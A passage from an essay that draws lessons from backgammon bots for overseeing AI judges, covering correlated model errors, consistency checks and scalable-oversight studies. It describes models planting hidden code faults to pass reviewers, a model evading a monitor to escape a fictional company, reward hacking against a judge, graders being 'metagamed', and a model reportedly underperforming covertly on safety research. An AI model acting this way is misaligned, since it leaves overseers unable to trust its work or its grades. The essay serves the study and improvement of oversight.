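so the plan loses money. If the bot keeps redoubling until the cube reaches 64, the plan makes 2.26 points a game. These numbers are invented, but they show why Chow's proposed way of beating a bot depended on the bot raising the stakes again and again. Strehl's runaway games, about two in a million, don't tell us how often a person could bring this about, because neither bot in those games was trying to.

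None of the accounts of back games by Adams, Chow, Strehl and GNU Backgammon's developers describes a strategy that has made a profit against a current bot over a long series. Such a strategy is plausible, as Chow guessed, but no one has yet demonstrated one.

The lack of a known attack is only weak reassurance. Go players had used KataGo for about three years before the cyclic attack, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness earlier. A similar experiment would be practical in backgammon, because anyone can run a frozen copy of GNU Backgammon and train an adversary against it with the cube in play. Fast programs can easily play the roughly 3,600 games needed to detect an edge of 0.1 points. Runaway cubes would make the results vary far more, so the experiment would need more games. It would also test Michel's repair of GNU's prime-rolling, which used a few hundred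 hand-picked positions and may have the same limits as Wu's repair.

### Average accuracy and accuracy under attack

Match results and error rates measure how well a bot does on the positions that normally arise. If positions of type *i* arise *p*ᵢ times per game on average, and the bot loses *e*ᵢ points each time, its average loss per game is

*p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + *p*₃*e*₃ + …

An attacker makes the bot's existing errors matter more often. Suppose a bot loses 0.3 points in a type of position that normally arises once in 10,000 games. The average loss is 0.00003 points a game, too small to detect in any realistic match. Against an opponent who can reach that position in one game in five, the bot loses 0.06 points a game, 2,000 times as much.

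Researchers measure a program's worst case by its exploitability, which is how much more the best possible counter-strategy would win against it than against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a game as large as Go. A successful attack shows that a program is at least that exploitable, but a program that withstands one attack may still lose to a better attacker.

How far players can rely on a bot's average accuracy depends on who chooses the positions. Someone reviewing their own matches can mostly rely on it, because neither player was trying to mislead the bot, though back games call for extra care. In a proposition bet, however, a player who has found a type of position that eXtreme Gammon misjudges could offer bets on it to people who trust the program, and they would be more likely to accept because its average accuracy is excellent. Similarly, AI systems trained to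 score well with an automated judge can end up exploiting its mistakes, even if nobody intends it.

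## What backgammon suggests for overseeing AI judges

Companies and researchers already use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to score other models' answers, label training data and review code, because human graders are slow and expensive. Some would also like the models to judge which research projects are worth doing. A person reading a model's verdict is in much the same position as a backgammon player reading an equity from Jellyfish in 1995, but usually has less protection against mistakes.

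Six conditions protected backgammon players, and AI judges meet them only in part:

| Condition | Backgammon | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed final outcome | The rules decide who won and how many points | Clear for a proof, disputed for the value of a research idea |
| Cheap simulation to that outcome | A home computer plays thousands of games | Code tests run in seconds, but experiments can take days |
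| A judge with nothing to gain | Self-play rewarded only winning games | Training may reward pleasing a grader |
| Several independent builders | Hand-written rules and several separate networks | Several companies, whose models make similar mistakes |
| Exactly solved regions | Bear-offs and Hypergammon | Computer-checked proofs |
| Cheap mistakes | A wrong opening 2-1 loses about 0.0003 points a game | Some mistakes are trivial and others permanent |

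### Judging work that has no final score

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested AI judges on plans for AI safety research, where nobody can look up the right answer. They had a language model write 135 proposals for 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each prompt. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

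Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion raised this to 68%, but only where the researcher reported strong confidence. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimated that other experts would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

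The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time. The other models all scored within the range that guessing could produce. With only 92 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the experts.

Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. When both proposals came from the same prompt, the models often focused on how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 matched the experts on 69% of the 74 comparisons between proposals from different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 same-prompt comparisons, far worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18.

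These scores measure agreement with experts, who can be wrong. A model with better judgment than the ten researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them, just as Berliner's program would have lost marks for finding a better move than the one in the book. Tesauro's expert-taught network matched experts' moves more often than his self-taught network did, but lost to it over 10,000 games. Tesauro could find this out because backgammon has a final score, but nobody has carried out the 135 proposals to see which ones work.

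*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used experimental results instead of opinions. In each of eight AI research tasks, a model designed a series of experiments and a separate AI system wrote the code for them. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Designing experiments for a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing between proposals, and the model was newer than those in the TASTE results. Still, a model can produce good results even if it predicts experts' preferences poorly, so a low TASTE score doesn't prove poor research judgment.

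Results also take much more time and computing to get here than in backgammon. Each run in Sherburn's test could use up to 40 hours on a high-end AI chip or last up to five days, while Woolsey rolled out a play in a few minutes. Researchers have therefore looked for quicker substitutes. *TastyBench* used how fast a paper gathers citations, though its makers suspected this measure was flawed. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models came close on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. But popular research isn't necessarily good research. A similar test of backgammon programs in the 1970s would have rewarded slotting because it was popular then.

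### The nearest thing to a solved ending

Computer-checked proofs come closest to a bear-off database. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check works the same way whoever found the proof, even if they wanted to mislead people. People need to trust only that program and confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because a mistake in a definition can produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

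Tests of computer code offer much weaker protection, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models hide faults in programs. A model succeeded only if the faulty program passed all its original tests, gave a wrong answer on an input the model had chosen, and got past an AI reviewer.

People can test an AI judge on work they can check, as Bower tested Snowie on an exactly solved race. For example, they could ask the judge to grade informal proofs whose formal versions a computer has already checked. But a judge that scores well on such work may not do well on other work. Snowie played Bower's race well but misjudged Zare's redouble, even though both positions were bear-offs. Baig and colleagues likewise found that some models near the top of general benchmarks did no better than chance at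 comparing proposals.

### When judges share mistakes

A second judge helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models give the same wrong answer, using the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. It also collected 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

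On the leaderboard with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

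This reduces the value of a second opinion. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions, and each question has three wrong options. If their errors are independent, they give the same right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If instead both are wrong on 12% of questions and pick the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, they share a right answer 72% of the time and a wrong one 7.2% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right only 91% of the time. The second opinion still helps, but the error rate among agreed answers is more than four times as high.

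Shared errors also distort a judge's grades. Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as correct and used them to grade the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model is right on 60%, all of which the judge also gets right. If they give the same wrong answer on another 12%, the judge gives the weaker model a score of 72%. A perfect model would score only 80%, because it would lose a mark for each of the judge's mistakes. GNU's 2010 rollouts penalised better bots in the same way until volunteers rechecked the rollouts with a stronger program.

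Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether judges favor models that resemble them. They started from an existing measure of similarity:

similarity = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

The overlap is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would overlap on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually overlap on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and to use the probability a model gives each option.

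Nine models then graded written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this was because similar models were also more accurate, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

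Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, but could not say why. Both studies cover models from 2025 or earlier and rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, so the figures may not apply to current judges. But if the trend has continued, agreement between leading models is becoming weaker evidence that they are right, while people are finding it harder to check the models themselves.

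Backgammon players had a similar problem with back games, which several early bots undervalued. But the makers of those bots worked separately and used different methods, whereas companies that build language models train them on much of the same internet text, and many also train them on other models' output. The backgammon engines of 2026 that learned from GNU's evaluations are more comparable to language models.

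### Building a stronger judge from a weaker one

A rollout turns a weak judge into a stronger one. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a similar method for AI in general, called "capability amplification". A model splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the model combines their answers into a better one than it could have given directly. Developers can then train a new model to produce such answers in one step, and repeat the process with the new model.

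Backgammon programmers have done both parts of this. Rollouts let Tesauro and Galperin's simplest network choose moves almost as well as TD-Gammon did without lookahead. Later, Michel trained GNU's new networks on rollouts, so that their static evaluations gave some of the benefit of rollouts without the extra computing.

However, a full rollout has an advantage that amplification generally lacks. The rules decide the result of each game, so the average can correct the network's first estimate. If a model answers every smaller question and also combines the answers, the process may never use any information from outside the model. It then resembles a truncated rollout, in which the bot's evaluations replace the final results. Using more copies of the model would average out random errors but could leave a shared misunderstanding in place, as Galperin had feared for rollouts.

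A model can learn to do better than its teacher even without such a process. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing the 79.2% averaged by their teachers, which had specialised in the tasks. Tesauro and Sejnowski had thought a student could hardly surpass its teacher by instruction alone, but these students already knew things their teachers didn't. They improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed from their teachers', which is another reason for concern if models are becoming more alike.

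Engels and colleagues tried to calculate how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one that is working against it. They set up four games between a "Guard", which represents the supervisor, and a "Houdini", which tries to evade it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among the players.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for the hidden faults described earlier.
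- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company.

Models played both roles, and the results gave each model an Elo rating in each role. Elo is a rating scale from chess. If the Guard has rating *G* and the Houdini has rating *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its rating on a public chatbot leaderboard. In Debate, general ability helped judges but made little difference to debaters. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attacker more than the reviewer, mainly because stronger models were better at writing faulty programs that still worked. Once a model had written such a program, its general ability had little effect on how often the reviewer missed the fault.

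Developers might supervise a very strong system in stages, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next supervisor. Adding stages makes each one easier, but every stage has to succeed, so each also adds a chance to fail. Suppose the target system is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability but 300 points above it in the game, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The Guard then has a 200-point advantage in the game against a system of equal general ability. A single stage succeeds 15% of the time. With two stages, the gap in general ability at each is 250 points, which leaves a gap of 50 points in the game. Each stage then succeeds 43% of the time, and both succeed 18% of the time. With three stages, the chance that all of them succeed falls to 16%.

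Using the ratings from the four games, Engels and colleagues estimated the best possible success rate when the target is 400 points more capable than the first Guard:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge picking a side at random would succeed 50% of the time. These estimates come from simple games in which the researchers told one model to play the attacker, and no one ran the full chains. They show that supervision gets harder as the gap grows more reliably than they show how often supervision would fail in practice.

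Backgammon had a chain of this kind too. Snowie's rollouts ranked GNU first, GNU's rollouts ranked eXtreme Gammon first, and players then used eXtreme Gammon as the referee. The chain worked because each new referee could play games to the end, so it didn't have to rely on the previous referee's verdicts. Unlike the Houdinis, the bots also weren't trying to deceive the referee.

Debate, like a prop, has two sides with opposite interests test a disputed claim. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that such contests are meant to bring out information a weaker judge might miss. But the rules of the game determine who wins the money in a prop, while a debate is settled by the judge's opinion. A judge who can't follow the arguments may pick the more persuasive side.

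### Checks that need no right answer

People can sometimes prove that a judge has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a general method, which is to find questions whose true answers must be related in a known way and test whether the model's answers fit that relationship. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one figure must be wrong.

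They tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. For example, rotating a position with no pawns and no castling shouldn't change its value, and neither should playing the only legal move. The table shows how often the program's two evaluations differed by more than a given amount:

| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
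|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but some were severe. In one position from a master-level game, the program put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move. After that move, it put the chance at 0%, because White could force checkmate. Eight times as much search reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A method that deliberately looked for positions with inconsistent evaluations found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

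Dahl had described a similar check for backgammon in 1995, noting that a correct evaluator gives the same equity with and without lookahead. He added that it must also score finished games correctly. Otherwise, a program could give every position a value of zero and be perfectly consistent. A judge of research proposals usually has no equivalent of a finished game to rule this out. Consistency checks can therefore show that such a judge is unreliable, but passing them is weak evidence that it is right.

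Consistency checks are still useful for language models. Goel and colleagues recommended using them alongside AI evaluators, and Baig and colleagues tried one by reversing the order of the two proposals. This changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models whose probabilities changed most also tended to match the experts least, even though Baig and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the two orders before scoring the models. Anyone using a model to compare two pieces of work can run this check without expert labels.

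### Training against a judge

Backgammon bots that learned by self-play were trained to win games, but developers often train language models to produce answers that a judge model rates highly. The model being trained can then learn to exploit any mistake in the judge's ratings.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model's honest attempts at a task succeed half the time, and the judge grades them perfectly. But on one attempt in 1,000, the model uses a trick that doesn't solve the task and always fools the judge. Each round of training makes honest attempts and tricks more common in proportion to how often they pass. Tricks pass twice as often, so the ratio of tricks to honest attempts doubles every round.

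| Rounds of training | Share of attempts that use the trick | Attempts the judge passes | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 51% | 75% | 25% |
| 20 | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost none |

Before training, the judge was right on 99.9% of attempts, so an ordinary accuracy test would have found almost no errors. After ten rounds, its ratings are much higher, but the model solves half as many tasks. Real training can also improve the honest attempts, so the outcome won't always be this bad. But we can't tell from the judge's ratings alone whether the model is solving more tasks or exploiting the judge's errors.

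Some recent models do seem to pay attention to their graders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "metagaming", in which a model considers in its written reasoning how someone will grade or reward its work. The card also warns that failing to observe failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. One commentator, Mowshowitz (2026), relied partly on other users' reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and thought the model's successor was very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted.

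A judge could also have something to gain from its verdict. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that the model did worse on safety research than it could have and didn't disclose this. The evidence concerns the model's own research, not its grading of other people's, but developers may want to use the same models for both. Jellyfish undervalued back games no matter who was playing them, so experts could learn where to expect the error, but a judge that slanted its verdicts on purpose might limit this to cases where it expected nobody to check.

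Anthropic had AI agents develop ways to reduce failures such as deception in small models, with the goal of improving scores on safety benchmarks. The researchers then tested the best method in an audit with longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times as large. It worked in both tests, which makes it less likely that the agents had only found a way to exploit the original benchmarks.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people can delegate tasks with an easily verified numerical result even to AI systems they don't trust. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. This division of labor fits the backgammon experience well, as long as the number really is hard to manipulate. A judge's rating doesn't qualify just because it is a number.

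### How much a board game can teach

Backgammon may be too easy a case for us to learn much from it about AI judges. It has fixed rules and a single measure of success, and players could test a bot's verdict the same evening. Mistakes also did little harm. If the experts who gave up slotting were wrong, they could go back to it ten years later.

A backgammon player can lose equity on one move and still come out ahead over the year, but in some uses of AI judges, one mistake can cause a permanent failure that good verdicts elsewhere can't make up for. Engels and colleagues note that if each act of supervision has a probability *p* of permanent failure, the chance of avoiding one over *N* independent acts is (1 − *p*)^*N*. At *p* = 1%, this falls below half after 69 acts.

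The bots' success is therefore weak evidence that people can safely defer to AI judges in general, and their failures are more informative. Even though all six conditions were favorable in backgammon, experts relied for years on rollouts that undervalued back games, and GNU's doubling fault lasted until volunteers compared GNU with other programs. There is little reason to expect fewer hidden errors from AI judges in fields where the conditions are worse.

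The history also helps to separate useful checks from merely impressive ones. The 600-game contest of 1997 attracted the most attention but left a wide range of possibilities open, and it tested none of Jellyfish's equities. Players learned more from long rollouts, from bots built in different ways, and from positions they could work out exactly. Several of these methods have close equivalents for AI judges:

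- Check a random sample of verdicts that nobody disputes. Depreli's volunteers rolled out only the decisions on which bots disagreed, so about seven in eight went unchecked. Two AI judges that share a mistake will leave the same kind of gap.
- Give more weight to a verdict that goes against the judge's likely bias. GNU's rollouts were convincing when they ranked eXtreme Gammon ahead of GNU. A judge's high rating of a model from the same company deserves less trust.
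- Look for a limit that people can calculate themselves. Hwa needed only the number of checkers and the odds of rolling doubles to show that a rollout of 1,296 games was badly wrong. A reviewer might similarly show that a claimed result would need more data or computing than the experiment used.
- Don't treat repeated runs of one judge as independent evidence. Even Bower's million-game rollouts couldn't remove Snowie's own errors, and asking a language model the same question 100 times has the same limitation.
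- Test any general lesson on new cases. Players who saw the bots reject a few opening slots began to miss good slots elsewhere. Storer was more careful, and altered a position to test Bagai's explanation of a play.
- Keep the original work as well as the grades. Chow could find errors in Wiggins's book years later because it printed the positions. If a company stores only an AI judge's scores, it can't regrade the work when a better judge becomes available.
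- Send the judge's known weak spots to a stronger check, and keep a record of where they are. Zare distrusted particular kinds of cube decision because he had seen Snowie get them wrong.
- Before training a model against a judge, train an attacker against a frozen copy of that judge, and keep another judge out of the training altogether. KataGo's record against professionals gave no hint of the cyclic attack, and its repairs failed against new attackers. After each repair, the developers should therefore train a new attacker, because the old one will show only that the judge has learned to handle the old attack.
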